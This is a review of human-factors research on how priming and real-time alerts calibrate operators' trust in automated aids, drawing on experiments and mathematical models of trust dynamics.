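# Priming and real-time alerts as ways to calibrate operators' trust in automation

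## Trust, reliability and the two moments at which trust can be adjusted

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with equipment, have studied it since the 1980s, mostly for workplaces where one person supervises automation that does most of the work and sometimes gets it wrong. Designers can adjust that person's trust before the task, through what they say about the system (priming), or during it, through on-screen or audible messages (in-task alerts).

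An operator here is anyone who supervises or uses an automated system and can accept, correct or override it. One example is a person supervising four unmanned vehicles that search an area for targets. A scheduling program proposes where each vehicle should go, and the operator accepts the plan or changes it, much as volunteers did in an experiment at MIT. The scheduler is good but imperfect. An operator who trusts it too much accepts poor plans along with good ones, and one who trusts it too little reworks plans that needed no changes. While she is re-routing one vehicle, nobody is watching the other three.

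Both errors happen outside the laboratory. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See on which most later models build, describes the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. It also describes the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their potential benefit.

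### Trust, reliance and the calibration gap

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the automation or following its advice. It depends on trust but also, among other things, on workload, the operator's confidence in her own skill, and the effort it takes to switch the automation on. An operator may trust an automated scheduler and still plan by hand because that is quicker, or doubt it and accept its plan because she has no time to check.

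Reliability is the probability that the automation does its task correctly under given conditions. The last three words matter, since a scheduler that plans well with good radio links may plan badly without them. Calibration is the match between trust and reliability, and a signed difference expresses it:

calibration gap = operator's estimate of the chance of success − true chance of success

A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is undertrust (some authors say "distrust"). Suppose the operator believes that 95 of every 100 plans are sound, when only 80 are. The gap is 0.95 − 0.80 = +0.15. If the radio links then fail and only 60 of every 100 plans are sound, the gap widens to +0.35, even though the operator's belief has not changed.

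The formula follows *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024), which treats calibration as the difference between believed and actual trustworthiness. The formula simplifies trust to a probability estimate, which is a belief, whereas trust in Lee and See's sense is an attitude that rests on several beliefs, including those about how the automation works and what its designers built it for.

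A gap between the operator's estimate of the scheduler's reliability and its true reliability changes the outcome only when the threshold below which she should plan by hand lies between the two. Suppose she would get 85 plans in 100 right by hand, ignoring the time it takes her, and the scheduler gets 80 right. She should plan by hand. If she believes the scheduler gets 95 right, she accepts its plans and gets five fewer right in every hundred. If she believes it gets 84 right, she still overtrusts it slightly but correctly plans by hand. Now suppose the other vehicles keep her so busy that she would get only 70 right by hand. Her overtrust is then harmless, but undertrust could do harm. If she estimated the scheduler at 60, she would plan by hand and get ten fewer right in every hundred.

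Trust can match reliability on average and still be poorly calibrated from moment to moment. Suppose a detection aid is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog, and there is fog half the time. An operator who always assumes the aid is 70% reliable is correct on average, but she underestimates it by 20 percentage points in clear weather and overestimates it by 20 points in fog. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, which is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. They distinguish this from resolution, the degree to which large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust.

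The subtraction also requires a true probability. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration presupposes a known correct answer, a benchmark that does not change during the interaction, and settled goals and options. In their example, a hiker's AI tool correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and injures his head. His trust in the answer was well placed, but the decision still turned out badly. The objection applies strongly to AI assistants that advise on open-ended legal or personal questions, but much less to the laboratory tasks that supply most of the evidence on priming and alerts, because the experimenter sets the error rate and knows which answers are right.

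### How researchers measure trust

The best-known measure of trust is a questionnaire of twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which respondents score from 1 to 7. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, developed it from words related to trust and distrust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words by their relation to trust and described trust and distrust in writing. After additions and deletions, 96 words remained. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust, and the two sets of ratings were strongly negatively correlated (−0.95 or −0.96). Further participants judged how similar pairs of words were, and a cluster analysis of those judgments produced the groups of words on which the twelve statements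 are based.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because of those correlations. But the correlations concern what words mean, not how people feel about a particular machine, and researchers still dispute whether distrust is a separate dimension. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust in automated vehicles* that a second dimension may be an artefact, since people tend to answer negatively worded items differently from positively worded ones, whatever the topic. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the questionnaire by the HRI Scale Database, raises the more basic objection that participants had rated single words, and it is unclear whether anyone ever tested the finished statements.

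A twelve-statement questionnaire takes time to complete, so experimenters usually give it between trials. To follow trust within a task, they use a single rating, often a slider beside a sentence such as "I can trust the automated detection system". A single rating interrupts the task less but measures trust less well. Walker and colleagues advise using one-item measures only where there is no alternative, and backing them up with later studies.

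Neither kind of rating gives the calibration gap directly, because one cannot subtract a reliability of 0.80 from a score of 5.5 out of 7. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers, all reporting laboratory or online studies, and found that researchers usually test instead whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. People can pass this test while overtrusting both systems. For example, if they estimate that a 90% reliable system is 98% reliable and a 60% reliable system is 85% reliable, they have ranked the two correctly but overestimated the weaker one by 25 percentage points.

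The remaining option is to record what operators do: whether they switch the automation on, accept its advice or override it, and how quickly they act. An experimenter who knows the best policy can then count departures from it, as 18 of the surveyed papers did. Behaviour is easy to count, but it doesn't show why an operator relied on the automation. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a person may rely on an aid simply to save effort.

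### When ratings and behaviour part

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) measured trust in an automated aid as its reliability changed. Participants recruited online looked at patterns of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and chose the more common colour. They then saw the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group of 40 people and fell from 100% to 50% for another 40. Participants rated their trust on a slider every ten trials.

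The experimenters scored dependence, their term for reliance on advice, as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer. Dependence gradually rose in the group whose aid improved and fell in the group whose aid worsened, and the difference between those trends was statistically significant (p < .001). Trust ratings did not differ between the groups or change over the session.

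The behavioural effect is small, and neither group's trend was significant on its own. Final accuracy followed the aid's reliability much more strongly, but that is weak support for a change in behaviour, because people who switch at a constant rate will also score better as the advice improves. The experiment does show that trust ratings can stay flat while behaviour changes, at least when trust is rated on a single slider.

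A study of professional users found a wider separation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a technical report of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 Army aviators complete four five-minute trials of a flight-like simulation. Each trial combined target tracking, resource management, system monitoring and communications, and the aviators could hand any of these tasks to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. They filled in a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation before the trials, and the twelve-statement questionnaire after each one.

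Aviators who were generally more willing to trust gave higher trust ratings after the trials. Neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they engaged it unprompted, or whether they engaged it when prompted. The type of task and the workload did predict use. Aviators handed over tracking and resource management more readily than the other two tasks, and they followed prompts more often when they felt busier. The automation's reliability had no detectable effect on use.

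With 17 people, a null result cannot rule out a modest link between trust and use, and the contrast between 70% and 90% is narrow, as Ranes and colleagues acknowledge. The measures also differed in scope, since one questionnaire score covered a whole trial while the aviators chose separately for each of four jobs. Walker and colleagues, however, cite a study of automated driving by Hergeth and colleagues in which a single trust rating was closely related to how often drivers checked on the car. Ratings and behaviour are therefore sometimes related, but an experimenter who has measured only one of them has no basis for a claim about the other.

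### Before the task and during it

Priming is information about the automation, or an impression of it, that the operator receives before the task. It sets her initial trust, which is the trust she holds before she has used the system. A prime may be a reliability figure, an account of known weaknesses, or a remark that other users think highly of the system. Her own experience then revises her initial trust, and the result is called learned trust. Lucas and colleagues argue that people with no other information commonly assume a machine is perfect. If so, a useful prime will often have to lower trust.

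A prime can raise trust and worsen calibration at the same time, although the field habitually treats more trust as better. Suppose an operator rates the scheduler's chance of success at 0.75 when it is really 0.80, an underestimate of 0.05. A very favorable introduction then lifts her estimate to 0.95. The 0.20 rise in trust would count as a success on a questionnaire, but her error has tripled to 0.15. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their survey any study that tried only to raise or lower trust without matching it to the system's ability. They class a system's reputation or human-like appearance as an unwarranted cue, because neither makes the system more reliable.

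The right level of trust therefore depends on the system. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) propose that a general readiness to trust should be moderate to high, and that the answer "I trust it completely" may signal overtrust. This is sensible as a warning sign but falls short as a measure of calibration, because even moderate trust is too much for an aid that is right half the time.

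An in-task alert, sometimes called a trust calibration cue, is a message that prompts the operator to trust the automation more or less during the task. It may report that the system's confidence is low or that conditions have changed, or it may respond to the operator's pattern of accepting and overriding the automation. Alerts can also be wrong, and the share that are correct is called their positive predictive value. If ten alerts sound and six are justified, the value is 0.6.

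Primes and alerts differ in timing and usually also in content. A prime tends to be general and the same for everyone, while an alert tends to concern current conditions. Timing and content can vary independently, as four possible messages about the scheduler show.

| Content | Before the task | During the task |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | "About 80% of its plans are sound." | The same sentence, on screen throughout |
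| Performance by condition | "When radio links fail, only 60% of its plans are sound." | "Radio links have failed: only 60% of its plans are sound." |

If operators do better with the bottom-right message than with the top-left one, an experimenter cannot tell whether the timing of the alert helped them or the information about the radio links did. Many studies have this design. Comparing the two messages in the bottom row comes much closer to isolating timing, because both contain the same fact. An operator who hears it beforehand has to remember it and notice for herself that the links are down, whereas an operator who gets the alert does not have to do either.

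## How trust moves from first belief to experience

An operator who has only been told about an automated scheduler has to rely on that description. After she has watched it produce fifty plans and seen how they turned out, the description is a small part of what she knows and should count for less in her estimate of the scheduler's reliability, so the effect of a prime should fade. This argument fails if she never learns how the plans turned out, and it needs changing if the scheduler gets better or worse over time. The argument has been expressed as formulas in three models, which differ in how quickly a first impression fades and in the final level of trust.

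### Trust that carries over from trial to trial

In 1992 Lee and Moray published an early model of how trust changes over time. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, whose two pumps and heater could each run automatically or by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that trust rose slightly while the pump worked properly and fell steeply after it failed on trials 26 and 40.

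Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the formula as:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t. P is the plant's performance, which Lee and Moray measured as output divided by input, and F indicates whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults, while φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and faults still matter. a(t) is random noise.

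A prime changes the starting value of T in this formula, and φ₁ determines how long the effect lasts. If two operators start four points apart and then see identical trials, the performance and fault terms cancel when we subtract one operator's formula from the other's. Apart from noise, the difference after n trials is 4 × φ₁ⁿ. With φ₁ at 0.9 (a value chosen for illustration), the operators are 1.4 points apart after 10 trials and 0.06 apart after 40. With φ₁ at 0.5, the difference is practically zero after 10 trials.

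Researchers call this carry-over trust inertia. Because of it, one fault need not destroy an operator's trust, and a repaired machine does not regain her trust at once. Gao and Lee later expressed inertia with a single number, s:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + s·B(n) + ε(n)

B(n) is the operator's current belief about what the automation can do, and ε(n) is noise. A small s means high inertia.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that Lee and Moray's formula does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these terms. The formula is also hard to apply outside the experiment without new definitions of performance and faults. It ignores how much evidence supports the operator's trust, which matters for priming. It treats a trust level of 7 out of 10 the same whether the operator guessed it or took it from a report on a thousand tests, although the second operator has much better reason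 to keep it.

### Successes and failures as counts

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fill that gap by representing trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. Two numbers define its shape. In their model α stands for the operator's good experience with the automation and β for the bad, and predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

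trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. The starting values, α₀ and β₀, represent what the operator believed before the first trial. A prime changes these starting values, so it acts like additional earlier trials.

The numbers in this example are invented. The scheduler's true reliability is 0.70. One operator receives a positive prime, equivalent to having already seen 9 successes in 10 trials, and another receives a negative prime, equivalent to 5 in 10. Both then see the same plans, exactly 70% of which succeed, and each result adds 1 to the operator's count of successes or failures.

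| Trials observed | Estimate after positive prime | Estimate after negative prime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 90 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

After 10 trials, the first operator has 9 + 7 = 16 successes in 20, and the second has 5 + 7 = 12 in 20. The difference after n trials is 4 / (10 + n), so it halves over the first 10 trials and takes another 20 to halve again. In Lee and Moray's formula, by contrast, the difference shrinks by the same proportion on every trial.

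A prime lasts longer when the operator believes it more firmly. If the two primes had worked like 90 successes in 100 trials and 50 in 100, the starting estimates would have been unchanged at 0.90 and 0.50, but after 90 more trials they would still be 0.21 apart. How long a prime lasts depends on how many trials of experience the operator treats it as equal to, which a single rating of initial trust does not measure.

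Fading does not guarantee calibration either. With constant reliability r, Guo and Yang's formula settles at:

r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ)

This equals r only if successes and failures carry the same weight. If a failure counts twice as much as a success, the trust of an operator using the 0.70 scheduler ends up at 0.54, regardless of how she was primed.

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. An imperfect detector helped them, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model used the first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and data from the other 38 people. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type. However, Guo and Yang had reduced the rival models to one input, the automation's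 record of successes and failures. The comparison therefore supports their way of updating trust but does not test the rival models in their original form.

The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust swung widely throughout, and four people reported very low trust almost all the time, whatever the detector did. Guo and Yang also inferred the starting counts from the ratings rather than setting them with a prime. The study supports counting as a description of how most people learn from outcomes, but how many trials a given prime is worth has not been measured.

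### Expectations, disappointment and delay

Clare's scheduling model (2013) covers almost the same situation as the running example. Its central idea is that trust responds to the gap between the performance an operator expects and the performance she perceives (summarised in Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*).

The calculation has several steps. The vehicles cover new ground at some rate, and the operator notices changes in that rate only after a delay. She also has an expected rate, which starts at some level and drifts slowly towards what she perceives. The gap between them is:

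g = (expected performance − perceived performance) / expected performance

If she expects the vehicles to search 4 map cells a second and perceives 3, the gap is 0.25. An S-shaped curve converts the gap into perceived capability, C, between 0 and 1:

C = 1 / (1 + exp(k(g − g₀)))

Here g₀ is the gap at which perceived capability falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. Trust then moves towards C at a speed that depends on a time constant, τ:

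rate of change of trust = (C − T) / τ

If an operator's trust starts at 0.80 and the gap stays at a level where C is 0.50, her trust falls about 63% of the way to 0.50 after a time τ, reaching 0.61. A long τ means high inertia, so her trust changes slowly.

Initial trust and initial expectation are separate quantities in this model, and a prime may change either. A boost to initial trust alone fades proportionally, as in Lee and Moray's formula. Higher initial expectations widen the gap between expectation and experience, which lowers perceived capability and, in turn, trust. A very positive introduction that raises both would therefore make the operator's trust high at first but more likely to fall.

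The model also implies that when a scheduler performs steadily, the operator's expectations eventually match what she perceives, and perceived capability returns to the same value whether the scheduler is good or poor. Trust therefore depends more on whether the scheduler falls short of expectations than on how reliable it is. This may be adequate for a short mission, when expectations have little time to adjust, but it is less plausible for someone who uses the same scheduler for months.

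Trust also affects later performance in Clare's model, because an operator with less trust intervenes more often, which changes how the vehicles search. According to Hussein and colleagues, Clare found that performance in the model was especially sensitive to initial trust and expectations. This led him to test priming on people.

### How single successes and failures change trust

Yang and colleagues measured the individual steps that such models try to describe. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each, then had them write about famous people for four minutes to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, participants saw one of the earlier pictures beside a new one and chose the picture they remembered. They then saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, and learned whether it was correct. Because there were only two pictures, they could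 also tell whether the aid had been right. Finally, they rated their trust on a slider, which the experimenters converted to a 0–100 scale. The aid was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
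| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

The aid's failures changed trust much more than its successes did. When the participant was wrong both before and after the advice, trust fell by 4.2 points if the aid was wrong and rose by 1.6 if it was right. When the participant was right both times, trust fell by 3.7 or rose by 1.2. Both differences were statistically significant (p < .001).

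A person who simply counts outcomes would show much the same pattern, so it is weak evidence that people overreact to failure. At a trust level of 0.70, with equal weights, a failure lowers the Beta estimate 2.3 times as much as a success raises it, because there is more room to fall than to rise. Average trust at the end of the experiment was about 70 out of 100, and the observed ratios were 2.6 and 3.1. Guo and Yang's fitted values of wᶠ were generally larger than those of wˢ, which is better evidence that people give failures extra weight.

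Yang and colleagues also looked for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Participants who had first chosen correctly lost 5.0 points of trust when they followed a wrong recommendation and ended up wrong, but only 3.7 when they ignored it and stayed right (p = .01), even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Another possible explanation is that participants, who chose whether to follow the aid, may have trusted it more on the trials where they switched to its answer, and so had more trust to lose. When the recommendation was correct, the final outcome made no significant difference to the change in trust.

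The contrast effect in this experiment concerns how the aid's result compares with the participant's own. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's wrong first choice, but by only 1.2 points when the first choice was already right (p < .001). Trust fell by 5.0 points when the aid misled a participant whose first choice was right and by 4.2 points when both were wrong, but this difference was not significant at the conventional level (p = .07). Operators who are good at the task may therefore gain trust more slowly than poor ones, even when both see the aid perform equally well.

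After the last of the 40 trials, average trust was 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid, so people had evidently learned something about reliability. Their general readiness to trust automation, which they had reported beforehand, still mattered. At the same reliability, people who scored ten points higher on this measure reported about 4.5 points more trust at the end. Forty trials with feedback therefore need not erase differences that people bring to a task, although this readiness is not a prime.

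Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of that readiness on the size of individual trust changes. If there were no effect at all, people who started with different levels of trust would keep that difference. But a five-point difference could disappear over 39 changes if each narrowed it by an average of 0.13 points, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

### When a prime should last

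The worked example assumes that the operator sees the outcome of all 90 trials. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model also assumes the operator sees every outcome, and that it assumes constant ability. If the operator sees no outcomes, neither count changes, and her estimate stays at 0.90 or 0.50 however long she works. This could easily happen with a scheduler, since an operator who accepts a plan rarely finds out whether another plan would have found more targets. Outcomes may also arrive late. In Guo and Yang's example, a home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment, and she finds out only at the doctor's office that the appointment had moved.

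More often, the operator sees only some outcomes, and her trust affects which ones. Suppose that in the worked example, the operator with the positive prime expects few problems, so she checks only one plan in ten, while the other operator checks them all. After 90 plans, the first operator's estimate is 0.81 and the second's is 0.68. The positive prime has lasted longer because it reduced the checking that would have corrected it.

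A negative prime can last if an operator learns about the automation only by using it, because low trust can keep her from using it. In Gao and Lee's model, the preference for automation over manual control is trust minus self-confidence. Williams, Yuh and Jain have since modelled the two as changing together in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*. For example, two operators might correctly expect to get 60% of plans right by hand, while the scheduler gets 70% right. If one expects the scheduler to get 90% right, she uses it, sees its results and lowers her estimate towards 70%. If the other expects it to get only 50% right, she plans by hand, sees none of its results and doesn't learn that it would do better.

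Operators may also notice failures more readily than successes, since a lost vehicle is more conspicuous than an efficient route. An operator who notices every failure but only half of the successes will settle at a trust level of 0.54 for the 0.70 scheduler, even if she weighs everything she notices equally. Counting failures double gives the same result, so a researcher could not tell from trust ratings alone whether the operator overreacts to failures or misses successes.

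If reliability drops after long use, the operator's own earlier experience keeps her estimate too high, and the original prime hardly matters. After 90 trials, the operator with the positive prime has 72 successes and 28 failures in her counts. If the scheduler's reliability then drops to 0.40, her estimate after another 10 trials is still 0.69. She needs 540 trials at the new level to come within 0.05 of the true value.

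An operator who gives recent outcomes more weight adjusts her estimate faster, but the estimate is also less stable. If each outcome enters Gao and Lee's formula as 1 or 0, and s is 0.1, her estimate falls on average from 0.72 to 0.44 within 20 trials of the drop. If reliability instead stayed at 0.70, her estimate would typically vary by about 0.10 on either side of the true value. No single s suits both a stable scheduler and one that can suddenly fail, unless the operator is told which situation she is in.

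### Where an alert enters

An alert can supply that information, and its effect depends on how the operator uses it. The operator with 72 successes and 28 failures estimates the scheduler's reliability at 0.72 when its true reliability drops to 0.40. If she treats an alert as further evidence, equivalent to perhaps five failures, her estimate falls only to 0.69. If the alert convinces her that her past experience is largely out of date, and she cuts both counts to a tenth, her estimate stays at 0.72 at first but falls to 0.56 after ten more trials. Without an alert, it would be 0.69 after those ten trials.

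She could also keep separate counts for separate conditions. After an alert that the radio links had failed, she would switch to the count for failed links, and her estimate could drop to 0.40 at once. When the links recovered, she could return to 0.72, because the poor results would not have entered her count for normal conditions. This suits a temporary fault better than discounting all her past experience, which would leave her with little evidence to use afterwards.

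Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, use a model of memory that works somewhat like separate counts. It stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome, and on-screen information about the automation forms part of the situation. The expected outcome is a weighted blend of past ones. Memories weigh more if they are recent, frequent or similar to the present situation. The first two enter through a quantity called activation:

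activation = log(Σ tⱼ⁻ᵈ) + noise

Each tⱼ is the time since one earlier encounter, and d sets how quickly memories fade.

In the study's visual search task, people could take an immediate hint from an automated assistant that was right 70% of the time, or wait five seconds for a hint from a human commander who was always right. The screen showed how many sensors the assistant was using, how old its data were, or both. After the same amount of experience, the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was comparable to people's ratings.

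In such a model, an alert that has often accompanied failures reminds the operator of them and immediately lowers her expectations of the automation. A new alert has no past outcomes associated with it, so she may not know what it means unless someone has explained it beforehand. Lebiere and colleagues also point out that missing or misleading cues can cause miscalibration. If an alert stops matching the automation's behaviour, the operator may keep relying on memories that no longer apply.

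An alert can also work as second-hand testimony. In *TIP* (2023), a model of teams of several people and robots, a person who hears how much a teammate trusts a robot compares that with her own trust and updates her counts. An alert could update her counts in the same way, weighted by how much she believes its source. Or it may prompt her to check a plan she would otherwise have accepted. The result of that check then updates her counts like any other outcome, and it can correct a belief set by priming even if the alert was false.

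## Priming before the task: what operators are told and how it changes trust

A prime can move trust too far, as the very favourable introduction did. It reduces an operator's error only if it shifts her estimate towards the true value by less than twice her calibration gap. For example, an operator who overestimates the scheduler by 0.10 benefits from any downward shift smaller than 0.20.

Designers seldom know an operator's g. A prime that states the true value avoids this problem because the operator can work out the shift herself. Lee and See distinguish three ways people form trust: they reason from evidence about the system (analytic), judge it by its category or by what others say about it (analogical), or go by feeling (affective). Evidence can bring an operator to the right estimate wherever she started, which feeling can't do because it has no correct value.

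| Kind of prime | Example for the scheduler | What it reveals about reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability figure | "80% of its plans are sound." | The average rate |
| Negative framing of that figure | "20% of its plans are unsound." | The same average rate |
| Capabilities and limits | "It plans badly when radio links fail." | Where errors are likely |
| Reputation or brand | "The same company makes a respected autopilot." | Something, if makers differ in quality |
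| Emotional image | A pleasant or disturbing photograph | Nothing |

### Choosing a reliability figure

A scheduler that only proposes plans has one obvious success rate, but an aid that raises alerts has several, which can differ widely. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three types of figure in an experiment at the University of Michigan. Their less reliable threat detector ran for 50 trials, 15 of which contained a threat. It sounded on 13 of those 15 trials and on 11 of the 35 trials without a threat.

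| Type of figure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | (13 + 24) / 50 | 74% |
| Positive predictive value: alerts that are right | 13 / 24 | 54% |
| Negative predictive value: silences that are right | 24 / 26 | 92% |
| Hit rate: threats that set off an alert | 13 / 15 | 87% |
| Correct rejection rate: safe trials without an alert | 24 / 35 | 69% |

An operator who hears an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right, which is 54%. If she knows only that the hit rate is 87%, she has to convert it with Bayes' rule:

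P(threat | alert) = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

Here h is the hit rate, f is the share of safe trials that set off an alert, and b is the base rate, the share of trials that contain a threat. People find this conversion hard and often leave out b. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that is right for 95% of bags with a threat and 95% of bags without one, where 1 bag in 100 contains a threat. Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat and 95 of those set off the alarm, as do 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. So 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real.

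In the experiment, 60 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while they looked for a person in four drone photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, and switching between them took half a second. The detector either played a spoken "Danger" warning or made no sound. Everyone worked with a 74% reliable detector for 50 trials and a 90% reliable one for another 50. Each participant received one of the three types of figure and first practised calculating it from an example.

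The experimenters announced the figures before the task and left them on the screen throughout. The study therefore compares the information in the figures, but it cannot separate the effect of hearing a figure in advance from that of seeing it during the task.

| | Overall success | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **74% reliable detector** | | | |
| Trust (0–100) | 53 | 53 | 59 |
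| Silences left unchecked | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Total score (maximum 15) | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| **90% reliable detector** | | | |
| Trust (0–100) | 77 | 72 | 70 |
| Silences left unchecked | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Total score (maximum 15) | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

The type of figure did not significantly affect trust ratings, but it had a large effect on behaviour (p < .001). When the detector was silent, people who knew the predictive values mostly left the photographs alone and tracked the circle instead. People who knew the hit and correct rejection rates checked the photographs far more often and scored significantly lower overall than either of the other groups.

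Du and colleagues judge these rates by how close they come to the negative predictive values, so that people should leave 92% of silences unchecked with one detector and 97% with the other. That standard is questionable because an operator cannot tell which silences are wrong, and if she checks 8% of them at random she will find only 8% of the missed threats. Given the scoring rules, it seems better to compare the points a check gains with the points it loses in tracking. Missing a threat lost a participant at most 5 points, and there was a missed threat in 2 of 26 silences, so a check after a silence gained at most 5 × 2/26 = 0.38 points on average. An operator should never check if checking loses more than that in tracking, and always check if it loses less. The participants with the predictive values came closest to Du and colleagues' standard, and they would also come closest to a policy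 of never checking.

After alerts, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they looked at the photographs, and all of them looked more often than Du and colleagues think they should have. Participants mentioned that the tracking task was boring, which may partly explain the checks, but checking may also have been sensible. With the 74% detector, 11 of 24 alerts were false, so a check could gain a participant up to 2.3 points on average, before any deduction for the delay.

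Predictive values have their own weakness because they depend on the base rate. Threats were present in 30% of the trials, and 54% of the 74% detector's alerts were right. If the same detector worked where only 1% of cases contained a threat, about 3% of its alerts would be right, even though its hit rate would be the same. An operator who had learned the laboratory figure would badly overtrust those alerts. Whoever supplies a predictive value has to calculate it for the place where the operator will work.

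### Whether a figure is better than none

Every participant in the Michigan study received some figure, so the study can't show whether a figure helps at all. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands addressed that question in 2009 with a simulated aid for telling friend from foe. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply always means the target is a friend, but no reply means "unknown", because the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. The researchers told only half of the participants how often "unknown" meant an enemy.

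*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report for Canada's defence research agency, describes how the experimenters scored participants' reliance on an aid. They recorded how often each participant fired at enemies and at friends, calculated the participant's readiness to fire from these rates, and compared it with the best level for that aid.

The best level of reliance depends on the aid, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 60% of "unknown" targets are enemies, so the odds of an enemy are 1.5 to 1. The soldier also sees a uniform that is twice as common among friends as among enemies, which halves the odds to 0.75 to 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, he should hold his fire. But if he wrongly believes that 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, his odds start at 4 to 1 and fall only to 2 to 1, so he fires. He has relied too much on the aid, and knowing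 the true figure would have prevented this.

Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability for themselves. According to Bryant, those who learned the true figure trusted and relied on the aid appropriately. This is better evidence of calibration than a rise in trust would be, because the experimenters compared behaviour with a calculated optimum.

The same experiment suggests that beliefs about an aid's reliability affect behaviour through trust. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated. This pattern fits Bryant's interpretation that trust links the two, but does not establish it. If belief affected reliance only through trust, and each step had a correlation of 0.5, belief and reliance would correlate at only 0.25. But the correlation could also be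 weak because participants were unsure of their own estimates.

Other experiments with disclosed figures have had mixed results, which Du and colleagues attribute partly to the type of figure. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) found that people chose a more appropriate strategy and performed better when told the overall success rate of software that identified targets for four unmanned aircraft. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) gave people a hit rate, telling them that a monitoring aid would correct "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults, and found no sign of a benefit to trust or performance. However, they compared their participants with those of an earlier study who had received no figure, so other differences between the two studies could have hidden an effect.

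Telling operators how many errors an aid has made can also correct an impression they have already formed. In three experiments published in 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues had nearly 275 students use automated or human aids in a visual detection task. In the experiment that Du and colleagues describe, participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 pictures of terrain. Half then learned how many errors their aid had made. All participants rated the aid and decided whether to rely on it for ten trials drawn at random from the 200. Those told the number of errors rated the aid more favourably, whether it was a machine or a person.

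Participants were given this figure after long experience with the aid but before the decision that counted. Their ratings may have been better because they had remembered the aid's errors more readily than its successes and so thought it worse than it was. In that case, the figure would have corrected their undertrust. But the ratings would also have been better if the figure had made them trust the aid too much.

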